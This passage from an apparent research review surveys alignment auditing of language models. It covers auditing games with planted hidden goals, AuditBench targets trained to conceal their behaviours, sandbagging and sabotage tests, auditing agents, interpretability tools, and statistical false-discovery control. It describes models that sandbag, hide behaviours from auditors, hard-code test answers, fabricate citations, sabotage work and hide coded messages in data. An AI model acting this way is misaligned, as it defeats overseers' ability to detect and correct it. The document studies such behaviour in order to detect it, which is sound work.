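Searching the training data was a more direct way to find the goal. An auditor who notices chocolate in a recipe that doesn't need it can search the data for "chocolate" and find an article about reward models that favour it. Marks and colleagues had in effect written the goal down in the data, and the three teams that could search it succeeded. Their success shows that auditors can trace a strange behaviour to its source in the data, but it is weaker evidence that they could infer a goal from behaviour alone, which the fourth team failed to do. If a model picks up a goal by accident, there may be no document that describes it.

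Auditors did worse in a later game about sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on tests of ability. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave auditors five models, two of which were sandbagging. The auditors classified one model correctly, and two after they were allowed to fine-tune the models. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. Several other techniques looked promising after the game, but Taylor and colleagues warn that this is not strong evidence that the techniques would have helped the auditors win, because the people testing them already knew which models were sandbagging.

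### Auditors that can play again

A human team can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Anthropic therefore built auditors from language models, which can start afresh each time (*Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, 2025). Its investigator agent could chat with the target, search the training data and use interpretability tools. In the game that Marks and colleagues had designed, it found the planted goal in 13% of runs.

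The auditing agent tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. The two-particle filter in Block Words had a similar weakness, and using more guesses mostly fixed it. Anthropic similarly ran many auditing agents in parallel and had another agent collect their findings and direct further work, which raised the success rate to 42%.

If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, four runs would give a 43% chance that at least one found the goal. Pooling many runs did no better, succeeding 42% of the time. Perhaps the runs kept producing the same wrong ideas, or the agent that collected their results overlooked correct answers. The 42% may also overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic used this game while developing it.

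Success depended mainly on searching the training data and using interpretability tools, as it had for the human teams. Anthropic also built an agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a target model. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read through many suspicious transcripts. A third agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher has named. Its tests worked in 88% of runs, so the agents were much better at testing a hypothesis than at coming up with one.

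### Fifty-six targets

We can learn little about auditing in general from one game with one secret. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 target models from Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Every target plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

Some behaviours, such as flattery, self-promotion and encouraging users to become attached to the assistant, appear in almost any chat. Others develop during a conversation or depend on what the user says. Targets may grow much more excitable, agree with users' mistakes, defend the dignity of objects, or withhold information that could help someone harm animals. Some lean against AI regulation, and others lean towards Russia's interests. One kind of target gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and ordinary feedback to everyone else. The remaining behaviours appear in technical work,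 where targets may invent citations about AI safety, write fixed answers that pass a programming test without solving the problem, design reward functions with loopholes, or put coded messages about AI welfare in synthetic training data.

The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. They trained one version of the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. They then used two methods to train each version not to confess. For both methods, they took conversations in which a questioner had got a model to admit its behaviour and rewrote them to remove the admission. One method trained the target to imitate the rewritten answers. The other, called KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. These combinations produced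 56 targets.

In the post announcing the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report that before KTO, document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and conversation-trained models on about 9%. After KTO, the rates fell to about 2% and 1%.

The auditor is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, then makes ten guesses. A run succeeds if a classifier finds the planted behaviour among the ten guesses, even if the other nine are wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the auditor 16 times on each target with each of 13 sets of tools, so each percentage below comes from 896 runs.

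| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Helper model writes raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Helper writes situations in which the target plays the user | 53.2% |
| Helper writes questions and the opening words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri with default scenarios | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

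With chat alone, the auditor reliably found behaviours that appear in most conversations but often missed those that appear only in particular settings. The target that favours Anthropic's researchers behaves normally with anyone who doesn't claim to work there. When the helper had such a target play the user, the target wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then compared how the target treated users from different companies, and identified the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions trained by imitation not to confess.

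### Scenarios that act as a list

Petri is an auditing tool that expands short instructions, called seeds, into long conversations with a target model. For AuditBench, it ran 106 default seeds three times on each target. A judge model scored the conversations, and the auditor could read summaries of the 50 most concerning or bizarre ones.

The Petri summaries helped auditors identify some behaviours and hindered them with others. Auditors identified deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and 17 without them, but identified concern about animals in 37 runs with them and 60 without. Most of Petri's default seeds create opportunities for serious sabotage, which has little to do with the planted behaviours. Auditors that read the summaries sent the target about a third as many messages of their own as auditors that didn't. Half of the auditors with summaries used these messages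 to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which auditors without Petri almost never raised. The seeds had become a list of candidate goals, and such a list can narrow an auditor's search as well as guide it.

Petri did better on an easier problem, with more seeds and a human reader. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used it to examine five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of which they had trained to sabotage work at Anthropic (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). Petri produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 seeds. A researcher who didn't know which models were saboteurs read the reports and some of the transcripts, and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

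Petri's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its judge had flagged clear sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but Petri's summary of thousands of conversations left this evidence out, partly because even the harmless models behaved erratically. The human researcher found it by reading the conversations with the highest scores. The test was easier than AuditBench in two respects. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to evade an audit, and the researcher had the right hypothesis from the start, because the task was to decide whether each model was a saboteur.

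Petri's conversations are also easy to distinguish from real use, which would matter if the target behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real system prompts, tools and code. Its transcripts then beat real interactions in 32.8% of realism comparisons, up from 4.6%.

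### Why good evidence may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigating agent, by giving each tool's output directly to a language model. Some tools revealed a lot about the target in these tests but did little to improve the agent's success rate.

Agents often used their tools poorly. In two thirds of the runs where they could have the target continue raw text, they never did. When they could write the opening words of the target's answer, they often chose words it would probably have produced anyway. A helper model removes this problem by writing 20 or 100 varied prompts per call. It also gives the auditor much more evidence, because tool outputs don't count toward the 25,000-token limit. Some of the jump from about 35% to 58% may therefore come from the auditor seeing more responses, and an agent that sent 100 prompts of its own would be a fairer comparison.

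Other tools misled the agents. Honesty steering takes a pattern computed from the difference between honest and dishonest answers and adds it to the target's internal activity. Steered targets often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agents followed these false leads. But a tool can score poorly because of how it was built. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, a 2026 paper on a different steering method, reports that its method succeeded about 83% to 91% of the time on document-trained targets, compared with 35% to 39% for the original steering tool and 42% to 44% without steering.

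The agents sometimes had relevant evidence but didn't form the right hypothesis. For the target that writes fixed answers to programming tests, a sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code, and didn't check whether the target was faking its solutions. Petri's summaries of another target clearly described its rising enthusiasm, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy. In both cases, an auditor who already suspected the right behaviour would have recognised the evidence, but an auditor without a list of candidate goals has to think of that behaviour first.

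A hint about the topic was sometimes enough for agents to identify the goal. With chat alone, agents discovered the opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs on one version of that target. They succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with features from a sparse autoencoder, which pointed to AI governance, and in 14 of 16 with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words.

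### Why documents leave clearer traces

Auditors' success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over all tools, auditors succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained targets that had learned by imitation not to confess, and in 22.2% of runs on conversation-trained targets that had gone through KTO.

A document-trained model has learned to predict sentences that say what PRISM-4 does, so it can write out a description of the behaviour, especially when a prompt looks like the start of a document rather than a chat. A conversation-trained model has learned the behaviour without being trained on a description of it, so an auditor has to notice a pattern in its answers and put it into words.

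This explains much of the success of raw text prompts. When a helper model wrote the prompts, auditors succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained targets after imitation training and 82.6% after KTO. The overall average was 58.0%, which implies a rate of about 31% on conversation-trained targets. On the hardest group, conversation-trained targets with KTO, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve lowered the auditor's success rate.

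Interpretability tools showed the same pattern. On document-trained targets with imitation training, the five tools that use the model's internal activity raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. After KTO, the same tools lowered success by three to four percentage points, whichever way the goal was planted. A tool tested only on the easier targets would therefore look useful for problems it can't solve. If harmful goals in real models come from practice and reward, and no text describes them, the conversation-trained targets are probably the better guide.

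### Searching for what other models lack

An auditor can also look for unusual internal features before it has any hypothesis about the target's goal. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, compare a target with a panel of four other models. They train one large sparse autoencoder on the activity of all four as they read the same text, which gives a shared set of 65,536 features called an atlas. To audit a new model, the program records which atlas features are active in the panel, z, and fits a matrix D that predicts the target's activity, h, from them. It then computes what is left:

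r = h − D·z

Suppose the models read a passage about desserts. The program uses the panel's features for cooking and sweetness to predict that the target's activity will be (4, 2, 0), but the actual activity is (4, 2, 3), which leaves a remainder of (0, 0, 3). A second sparse autoencoder learns features from many such remainders. If one of these features is active whenever the target recommends a certain brand of mousse, an auditor can read the passages that activate it most and guess what the target is doing.

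Wu and Che planted three goals in Mistral and Qwen models with about 7 billion parameters: promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, defending Ptolemy's theory of epicycles, and working the Flying Spaghetti Monster into answers. In six runs, three for each kind of model, the feature for the planted goal ranked first among those learned from the remainders. On Mistral, by comparison, the best relevant feature ranked 12th with a sparse autoencoder trained on the target alone, and 9th with one trained on the target and a single reference model. Suppressing the six top-ranked directions in the remainder reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of test answers to none.

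The ranking, however, relied on the researchers already knowing which prompts would bring the goal out, because it compared how active each feature was in answers that displayed the goal and in matched answers that didn't. An auditor without those prompts would have a much longer list of features to examine. On ordinary web text, the remainders produced 2,939 active features for Mistral and 6,723 for Qwen. The atlas had left more than half of the variation in each target's activity unexplained, and most of that variation has nothing to do with a hidden goal.

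Wu and Che also examined Qwen without planting anything. The remainders contained a group of features about emergency powers, suspending media during unrest, and putting law and order before individual rights. On prompts chosen for the test, Qwen refused every political question in one set and gave a law-and-order framing to every social issue in another. Suppressing these features lowered the refusal rate to 64% and the rate of law-and-order framing to 42%, while answers about mathematics, code, recipes and weather stayed essentially the same. This suggests that the features influence the answers, but there is no answer key for checking whether they amount to a goal.

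The method has no list of goals, but the choice of panel still determines what it can find, because "unusual" means unusual for that panel. Wu and Che point out that a panel containing models with a history closer to Qwen's might account for the same features, which would then no longer stand out. The method would also miss a fault that every reference model shares. If all four flatter their users, the atlas will predict the target's flattery and remove it from the remainder.

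### What a success rate leaves out

Most of AuditBench's planted items are behaviours. Only a few of their descriptions mention something the model wants, such as for users to become attached to it. A model may flatter users because it wants them to return, because flattery scored well in training, or with no further goal, and the classifier gives full credit for "it flatters users" in each case.

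A tool can reveal many of a model's planted behaviours without revealing the goal behind them. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used about 600 models with known planted behaviours to train a small add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. On AuditBench, auditors with the adapter succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool tested. They also attached the adapter to the open copy of the model that Marks and colleagues designed to seek high scores from reward models, and asked it 100 general questions. Its answers revealed 16 of the 52 planted behaviours, compared with 2 without the adapter, but never that goal. An auditor who learns that a model favours chocolate in recipes and unnecessary decimal places still has to work out what these behaviours have in common.

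Such self-descriptions can also be wrong. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) found planted behaviours that the adapter missed entirely. Their own version, which also uses the target's training data, detected all seven behaviours in their test.

The designers' choices also make the games easier. For AuditBench, Claude models wrote the documents and acted out the behaviours from short descriptions, and another Claude model did the auditing, so every planted behaviour is one that a Claude model can understand from a sentence. A goal that is hard to put into words would be hard for such an auditor to propose, and would probably never have entered the benchmark. Similarly, the generator in Block Words was fitted to a dictionary that contained every answer.

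Some audits may fail because the behaviour was only weakly planted in the model. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), Kane, Jiao and colleagues checked 13 AuditBench targets built on a smaller Qwen model. They required each target to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen. Only seven passed, and the targets for flattery and self-promotion were among the six that didn't. The main AuditBench results use the Llama versions, which all showed their behaviour more than the original Llama did, though to varying degrees.

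Kane and colleagues also tested a behaviour that nobody had planted. A large search by other researchers had found prompts on which a newer Qwen model claimed to have run code that it hadn't run. Kane and colleagues trained the model on examples of this behaviour while allowing only a small share of the adjustable weights to change, assuming that a model needs less change to adopt a behaviour it already has. With 5% of those weights, the model showed the behaviour at 64% of the level that unrestricted training produced. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which the search had not found, the figure was 0%. The method can confirm a suspected behaviour without the prompt that triggers it, but someone must first propose which behaviour to test.

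An auditor's success rate on planted behaviours also can't show how many natural ones it misses. Suppose an auditor finds 58% of planted behaviours, then examines a new model and reports five real ones. If natural behaviours are equally easy to find, the model has about nine and the auditor missed about four. If the auditor finds only 10% of natural behaviours, the model has about fifty and the auditor missed about forty-five. Planted behaviours could be easier to find because narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of a model's internal activity, while a behaviour that develops throughout training may be spread more widely.

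Some of AuditBench's target models had an unplanned defect. After the first experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviours they had not planted. In a fifth of the transcripts, the target had continued past the end of its answer and written a reply from an imaginary user. Nearly all of these targets had been trained with KTO, and the cause was that about 11% of the KTO training examples mistakenly had a user's message in place of the assistant's. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran all the experiments. In the original runs, an auditor that reported the fake replies would have received no credit for doing so, because the score counted only the planted behaviour.

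## Telling real findings from false ones

An auditor of an ordinary model has no answer key like AuditBench's, and some of its hypotheses will fit the evidence by chance. Suppose it tests 100 claims, of which 10 are true, and accepts a claim if evidence that strong would arise by chance at most 5% of the time. It will accept about four or five of the 90 false claims. If it also accepts eight of the true ones, at least a third of its findings are wrong.

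*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) compares running many analyses and reporting only the best one to fishing. A big catch on a single trip takes rare luck, but someone who goes dozens of times and reports only the largest fish will nearly always have a big one to show. If a false claim has probability γ of looking convincing in one analysis, it has probability 1 − (1 − γ)^m of looking convincing in at least one of m independent analyses. With γ at 2% and 20 analyses, this is 33%. With generative AI, each extra analysis takes almost no effort.

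In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many regions without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the test on a language model with random weights. Uncorrected tests found patterns in the model's activity that seemed to track whether a film review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests removes this error, but it does not remove non-identifiability, in which different explanations fit the same data equally well. That problem makes a spurious explanation more likely as the hypothesis space grows.

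### Behaviours as testable claims

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats a behaviour as a testable claim about how a target responds to some kind of input. Each claim has a null hypothesis that the behaviour is absent. In one example, the null is that a model asked to summarise a famous novel writes more than 100 words at most 20% of the time. A single long summary is compatible with this null, so it doesn't establish the behaviour. Rejecting the null counts as a discovery, and the discovery is false if the null was true.

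The false discovery proportion is the number of false discoveries divided by the total number of discoveries, or zero if there are no discoveries. The false discovery rate is the average of this proportion over many runs. Limiting the rate to 10% therefore allows the proportion to exceed 10% in some runs, as long as the average does not.

The researchers, at Google DeepMind, first tried five ways of letting language models search without a statistical test. The simplest was to ask the target to describe itself, and the most adaptive used an investigator agent modelled on AuditBench's. The methods had false discovery rates of 0.4 to 0.95. For example, one image model's description of itself led to the finding that it would fail to mirror intricate patterns or patterns on dark backgrounds, but the model passed 99 of 100 new tests.

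These rates are estimates, because nobody has a full list of any target's behaviours. For each discovery, a program sent the target 100 new queries and computed a p-value, the probability of evidence at least this strong if the null is true. The p-values of true nulls spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half of them exceed 0.5. The estimated number of false discoveries is therefore twice the number with p-values above 0.5. If three of ten discoveries are above 0.5, about six are false. This method overcounts claims that are clearly wrong, since nearly all of their p-values are high. But a simpler count of discoveries with p-values above 0.05 also gave high averages, from 38% to 84% on text tasks and from 49% to 62% on image tasks.

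### Betting against the null

Madras and colleagues use e-values to limit the rate. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) explains an e-value as the money a gambler holds after starting with $1 and betting against the null hypothesis. In *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (2024), Ramdas and Wang formally define it as a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null is true.

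A gambler can test the null hypothesis that an image model draws orange cats 20% of the time by betting against it. If the gambler suspects that the rate is 40%, the bet can multiply the money by 0.4/0.2 = 2 for each orange cat and by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 for each cat of another color. Under the null, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, so the gambler expects to gain nothing. Five orange cats in ten images turn $1 into $7.59, and two turn it into $0.40. If the null is true, the chance that $1 ever grows to $10 is at most 10%.

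The gambler bets the winnings again in the next round, so e-values from successive rounds multiply. An e-value of 3 followed by one of 4 gives 12. An auditor can look at the product after every round and decide whether to continue, which would invalidate an ordinary p-value. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, point out that an e-value of 3 is more useful than a p-value of 0.1 to whoever runs the next experiment, because the p-value is hard to combine with new results.

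Madras and colleagues compute a p-value for each batch of queries and convert it to an e-value with the formula e = κp^(κ−1), where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. With κ at 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5, and a p-value of 0.25 becomes 1. They multiply the e-values across batches, so two batches with p-values of 0.01 give 25.

### The eBH rule

Wang and Ramdas also devised the eBH rule, which determines how many hypotheses an auditor can accept. The auditor ranks K hypotheses from highest to lowest e-value, finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least K/(αk), and accepts the top k. Here α is the limit on the false discovery rate, so a limit of 10% gives a threshold of 10K/k.

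| Rank | E-value | Needed if planned for 10 hypotheses | Needed if planned for 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 100 | 400 |
| 2 | 60 | 50 | 200 |
| 3 | 40 | 33.3 | 133.3 |
| 4 | 5 | 25 | 100 |

With the same evidence, the rule accepts the first three hypotheses if 10 were planned and none if 40 were planned. The threshold is lower further down the ranking because one error is a smaller share of three discoveries than of one.

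The proof is short. If the rule accepts k hypotheses, each false hypothesis among them adds 1/k to the false discovery proportion. Its e-value E is at least K/(αk), so 1/k is at most αE/K. For any false hypothesis, E averages at most 1, and at most K hypotheses are false, so the average false discovery proportion is at most α. The proof only adds averages, so it holds even when the hypotheses are related. This suits a search by a language model, which may test "orange cats in kitchens" and "orange cats indoors" in the same run.

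### Why the number of hypotheses matters

The proof requires K to be fixed in advance, but an auditor rarely knows how many hypotheses it will test. With 400 queries in batches of 20, it could test 20 hypotheses with one batch each. If it plans for 20 but spends two batches on each, it tests only ten, and every threshold is twice as high as necessary. If it plans for too few, it has to stop early or discard some hypotheses.

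Setting K afterwards to the number of hypotheses actually tested isn't safe either. Suppose a false hypothesis reaches an e-value of 30 by luck after the auditor has tested three. If the auditor stops there, the threshold is 3/0.1 = 30 and the rule accepts the hypothesis. If the auditor had gone on to test ten, the hypothesis would have needed an e-value of 100 to be accepted on its own. Stopping after a lucky result makes K depend on the e-values, so the proof no longer works.

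Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, breaks this dependence. In each round, a language model called the selector chooses an earlier hypothesis or proposes a new one, and other parts of the program write the queries and run the test. DISCO places two restrictions on the search:

- It freezes a hypothesis once its e-value reaches 50 or it has had three batches, and the selector can't return to it.
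- The selector sees only whether each e-value is below 0.99, between 0.99 and 50, or at least 50. It never sees the exact value or the target's answers.

The selector therefore treats a false hypothesis with an e-value of 2 the same as one with an e-value of 45, so the difference can't influence how many more hypotheses it tests. DISCO can then apply eBH using the number of hypotheses it actually tested, after a small adjustment to α that it calculates by simulation.

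The 10% limit holds only if no false hypothesis reaches 50. Madras and colleagues put the probability of this at about 97% on average. In the worst case, every discovery in the other 3% or so of runs would be false, so the limit over all runs is closer to 13%.

### What DISCO found

The tests used two text tasks and three image tasks, with 400 to 900 queries per run. In Word Count, the program looked for dishes for which Gemini 3.5 Flash writes shorter recipes in English than in French. In Hedging, it looked for disputed topics on which GPT-4o-mini expresses no doubt. The image tasks were to test whether Gemini 3.1 Flash Image favours orange cats, whether it favours right-handed people, and whether it can complete a pattern by mirroring it.

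Adding eBH to the five unguarded methods cut their average false discovery rates to 2% or less on text and to between 7% and 19% on images. Madras and colleagues suspect that the rates above 10% came from hypotheses that were not properly testable. True discoveries also fell by 36% on average. The thresholds may not account for all of this loss, because reserving half the queries for testing left only half for the search.

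The next table shows the average number of true discoveries per run, meaning those that passed the check with 100 new queries. The middle column gives results for a search much like DISCO's, but with the number of hypotheses fixed in advance.

| Task (model that proposes) | Investigator agent with eBH | Number fixed in advance | DISCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word Count (Gemini) | 3.00 | 5.06 | 7.69 |
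| Word Count (GPT-4o) | 1.85 | 2.44 | 3.09 |
| Word Count (Claude) | 1.12 | 3.56 | 5.97 |
| Hedging (Gemini) | 6.15 | 6.50 | 11.69 |
| Cats (Gemini) | 4.00 | 3.14 | 6.50 |
| Handedness (Gemini) | 1.88 | 8.19 | 13.20 |
| Symmetry (Gemini) | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.05 |

DISCO averaged 7.11 on text and 6.92 on images, compared with 4.39 and 4.11 for the fixed-number search. It found, for example, that prompts for gentle cats produce more orange cats than prompts for angry cats do. It had no real advantage on Symmetry, perhaps because language models have poor intuitions about such an unusual task. Its estimated false discovery rate averaged 1% or less, far below the limit. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) describes the same excessive conservatism in eBH generally, which causes it to miss true discoveries.

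DISCO's results combine two versions, one that hides exact e-values and summaries of the target's answers from the selector and one that shows them. The version that shows them has a guarantee that weakens quickly if a hypothesis ends with an e-value just under 50. It made 5.28 true discoveries on text, compared with 8.94 for the version that hides them, and the two were about equal on images, so hiding the evidence did no harm in these tests.

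A cruder rule, which accepts any hypothesis whose e-value reaches 10 however many others the program tests, did nearly as well. It made 7.86 true discoveries on text and 5.92 on images, with an estimated false discovery rate of 1%. But it doesn't guarantee a low false discovery rate, and its rate exceeded the limit in a simulated search where real patterns were rare. If only one hypothesis in a hundred is true, the rule could accept about ten false ones for each true one. An auditor looking for a rare hidden goal is probably closer to that case.

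### False findings and missed ones

A method that reports nothing has a false discovery rate of zero. This happened in Hedging, where a search through fixed categories, combined with eBH, made no discoveries in any run. The guarantee on the false discovery rate covers only false findings among those reported, not true behaviours that the method missed.

A method can miss a true behaviour because the evidence for it was too weak. DISCO drops a hypothesis whose e-value falls below 0.99, so one unlucky batch can eliminate a true hypothesis. A larger budget would help in this case. A method can also miss a behaviour because the generator never proposed it, as with "skit" in the Block Words example. A better test would not help then, because the behaviour was never scored.

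The experiments reveal little about behaviours nobody proposed, because the program's instructions specified what to look for. The instructions for Cats named orange cats, and those for Symmetry listed the kinds of pattern and the background colours. The number of discoveries also doesn't show how varied they are. If a model draws almost everyone as right-handed, then writing, throwing and eating can each produce a true discovery, but all three describe the same bias.

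A true discovery can also be less impressive than it sounds. The null hypothesis in Word Count is that the English recipe is shorter than the French one at most 10% of the time. If the English recipe is shorter for 20% of soups, that is a true discovery, even though it is no shorter for the other 80%. Madras and colleagues add that a result may hold only for the kinds of prompt the program wrote.

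Code did the scoring in Word Count, Hedging and Symmetry, but in Cats and Handedness a language model had to judge the pictures. The test then certifies what the judge sees, including its errors. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give the relation between the true rate and the rate that a judge reports:

reported rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real cases that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other cases that it wrongly labels as real. If a judge recognises 90% of orange cats and calls 10% of the others orange, a true rate of 20% appears as 26%. Given enough images, a test will reject the null hypothesis that 20% of the cats are orange, even though it is true, because the judge's labels put the rate at 26%. The check with new queries used the same models as the search, so it could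 repeat the mistake and count the false discovery as true.

Feng and colleagues correct for this by having people label a small sample, estimating the judge's two error rates from it, and moving the threshold accordingly, with a margin for the uncertainty in those estimates. In the cat example, the null would become 26%. They designed the method to test whether a model's failure rate is below a fixed limit. An open-ended search would need more labels, because a judge that reliably recognises orange cats may be much worse at telling which hand a person is using.

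## How varied the proposals of language models are

No test can reveal a goal that nobody proposes, so an auditor may try to get a wider range of hypotheses by asking one model many times or by asking several models. Both help less than one might expect, because a language model tends to repeat the same few ideas, and other models propose some of them too.

### More samples from one model

Suppose a model could propose any of 100 goals, but five favourites make up 99% of its proposals and the other 95 share the remaining 1%. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HypoSpace*, derive an upper limit for such cases:

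expected number of different hypotheses ≤ K + N(1 − α)

Here K is the number of favourites, α is their share of the probability and N is the number of samples. On average, 100 samples produce at most six different goals, and 1,000 samples produce at most 15.

Chen and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025 on puzzles for which a program can list every valid answer. In one puzzle, the model is told which parts of a network respond when someone disturbs another part, and must propose causal diagrams that fit. GPT-5 made 160 proposals for puzzles with 160 valid diagrams. Every proposal was valid, but some were repeats, so they covered only 71% of the diagrams. When three models made three times as many proposals on a harder puzzle about logical rules, the share of rules they found changed by −9.9 to +1.8 percentage points. Making the sampling more random didn't reliably help either.

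The models also tended to give simple answers. In one test, none of seven models found a valid rule with more than three logical operators. When the researchers asked for rules of each length in turn, four models found some of the longer ones, but three models found fewer rules overall. This method also allocated requests based on the number of valid rules of each length, which an auditor looking for unknown goals wouldn't know.

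A simpler remedy is to keep the model's earlier proposals in its context. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin and Fokkens, 2025) compared independent samples with answers written in a single list and answers written one at a time with the earlier ones in context. Both alternatives gave more varied answers of similar quality.

### More models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time. It measured the similarity of two answers by converting each into a vector and comparing the vectors' directions, with 1 meaning the same direction. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to a single prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair.

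For each prompt, Jiang and colleagues also picked out the 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers. On average, these came from about eight models, whereas all 50 would have come from one model if each model's answers were distinct from the others'. They warn that combining models may therefore not produce real diversity.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these numbers lack a fair comparison. Jiang and colleagues compare them only with the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, about 0.11, which they call a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Any two sensible answers to the same question would be more alike than that. Schaeffer's team instead compared pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these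 pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them passed 0.8, depending on how the team sorted answers into ideas.

The figure of eight models is also hard to interpret, because nobody has measured what 25 writers with independent ideas would produce. If answers did not depend on which model wrote them, a group of 50 would contain about 22 of the 25 models. Eight lies between that extreme and the opposite one.

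Part of the original finding still holds. Even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61% of Jiang and colleagues' same-prompt pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 mostly newer models, and 80.5% of the answers included a river. But the answers also contained 36 other comparisons, such as a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. Of the 37 comparisons, 26 appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors, which is another reason for an auditor to ask for a list.

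Rewording the prompt also made the answers more varied. The researchers asked the model in one version to write as a poet known for startling images, and in another to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. Among answers that could be sorted by idea, these two versions cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0. This could easily be chance, so the evidence that prompting adds ideas is weak. However, the count may miss some new ideas, because the share of answers that fitted no clear idea roughly doubled.

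Neither paper compares models with people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot, but suspected that most of the "human" answers came from language models. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing collection of volunteers' answers to 390 prompts in 13 languages, and compares them with answers from 23 open models to the same prompts. The average similarity was 0.86 between two answers from the same model, 0.75 between answers from different models and 0.66 between answers from different people. Using different models therefore closed about half of the gap between one model and different people. There were only about three human answers per prompt, and they were about a quarter as long as the models' answers. Davey and colleagues found that length didn't explain the gap between a single model and people, but they didn't repeat this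 check for pairs of models.

None of these experiments tested hypotheses about an agent's goals. A request for a metaphor has no right answer, whereas several auditors may propose the same goal because the evidence supports it. Agreement between models is a problem only if they would propose the same goal even when the evidence supported a different one.

### Choosing models for a question

An auditor with a fixed budget can take more samples from one model only by taking fewer from another. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, using 18 open models and 50 answers per question. Their score is the total quality of the different answers, divided by the total that 50 different answers of the highest quality would have.

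| Source of the 50 answers | Questions from real chats | Hand-picked questions |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 23.8% | 47.0% |
| Two best models, 25 answers each | 25.6% | 45.6% |
| Random model for each question | 18.1% | 37.5% |
| Best model for each question, known in advance | 33.0% | 59.6% |

Adding a second model helped slightly on one set of questions and hurt slightly on the other. Picking the right model for each question would help much more, but a program that Liu and colleagues trained to do so reached only 26.3% on questions from real chats. An auditor would also lack the scores for past goal hypotheses needed to train such a program.

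Several models can also miss the same thing. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports a test in which five models looked for faults in a benchmark's tasks. Together they found 83% of the known faults exactly, or 96% counting partial descriptions. All five missed an ambiguous definition of "frequency ratio", even after receiving summaries of how AI agents had carried out the tasks.

### What the auditor reads first

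Background material can also change what an auditor tries. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to test coding agents for reward hacking (making a project's checks pass without doing the work), sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests. In every audit, the instructions named the behaviour to look for. Some auditors also received a real codebase as inspiration, while others received transcripts of the target on a related benchmark and the abstract of the paper that introduced that benchmark.

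Three judge models scored each audit from 1 to 10, with higher scores for clearer examples of the behaviour. The table shows the average reward-hacking scores, from about 20 audits for each combination.

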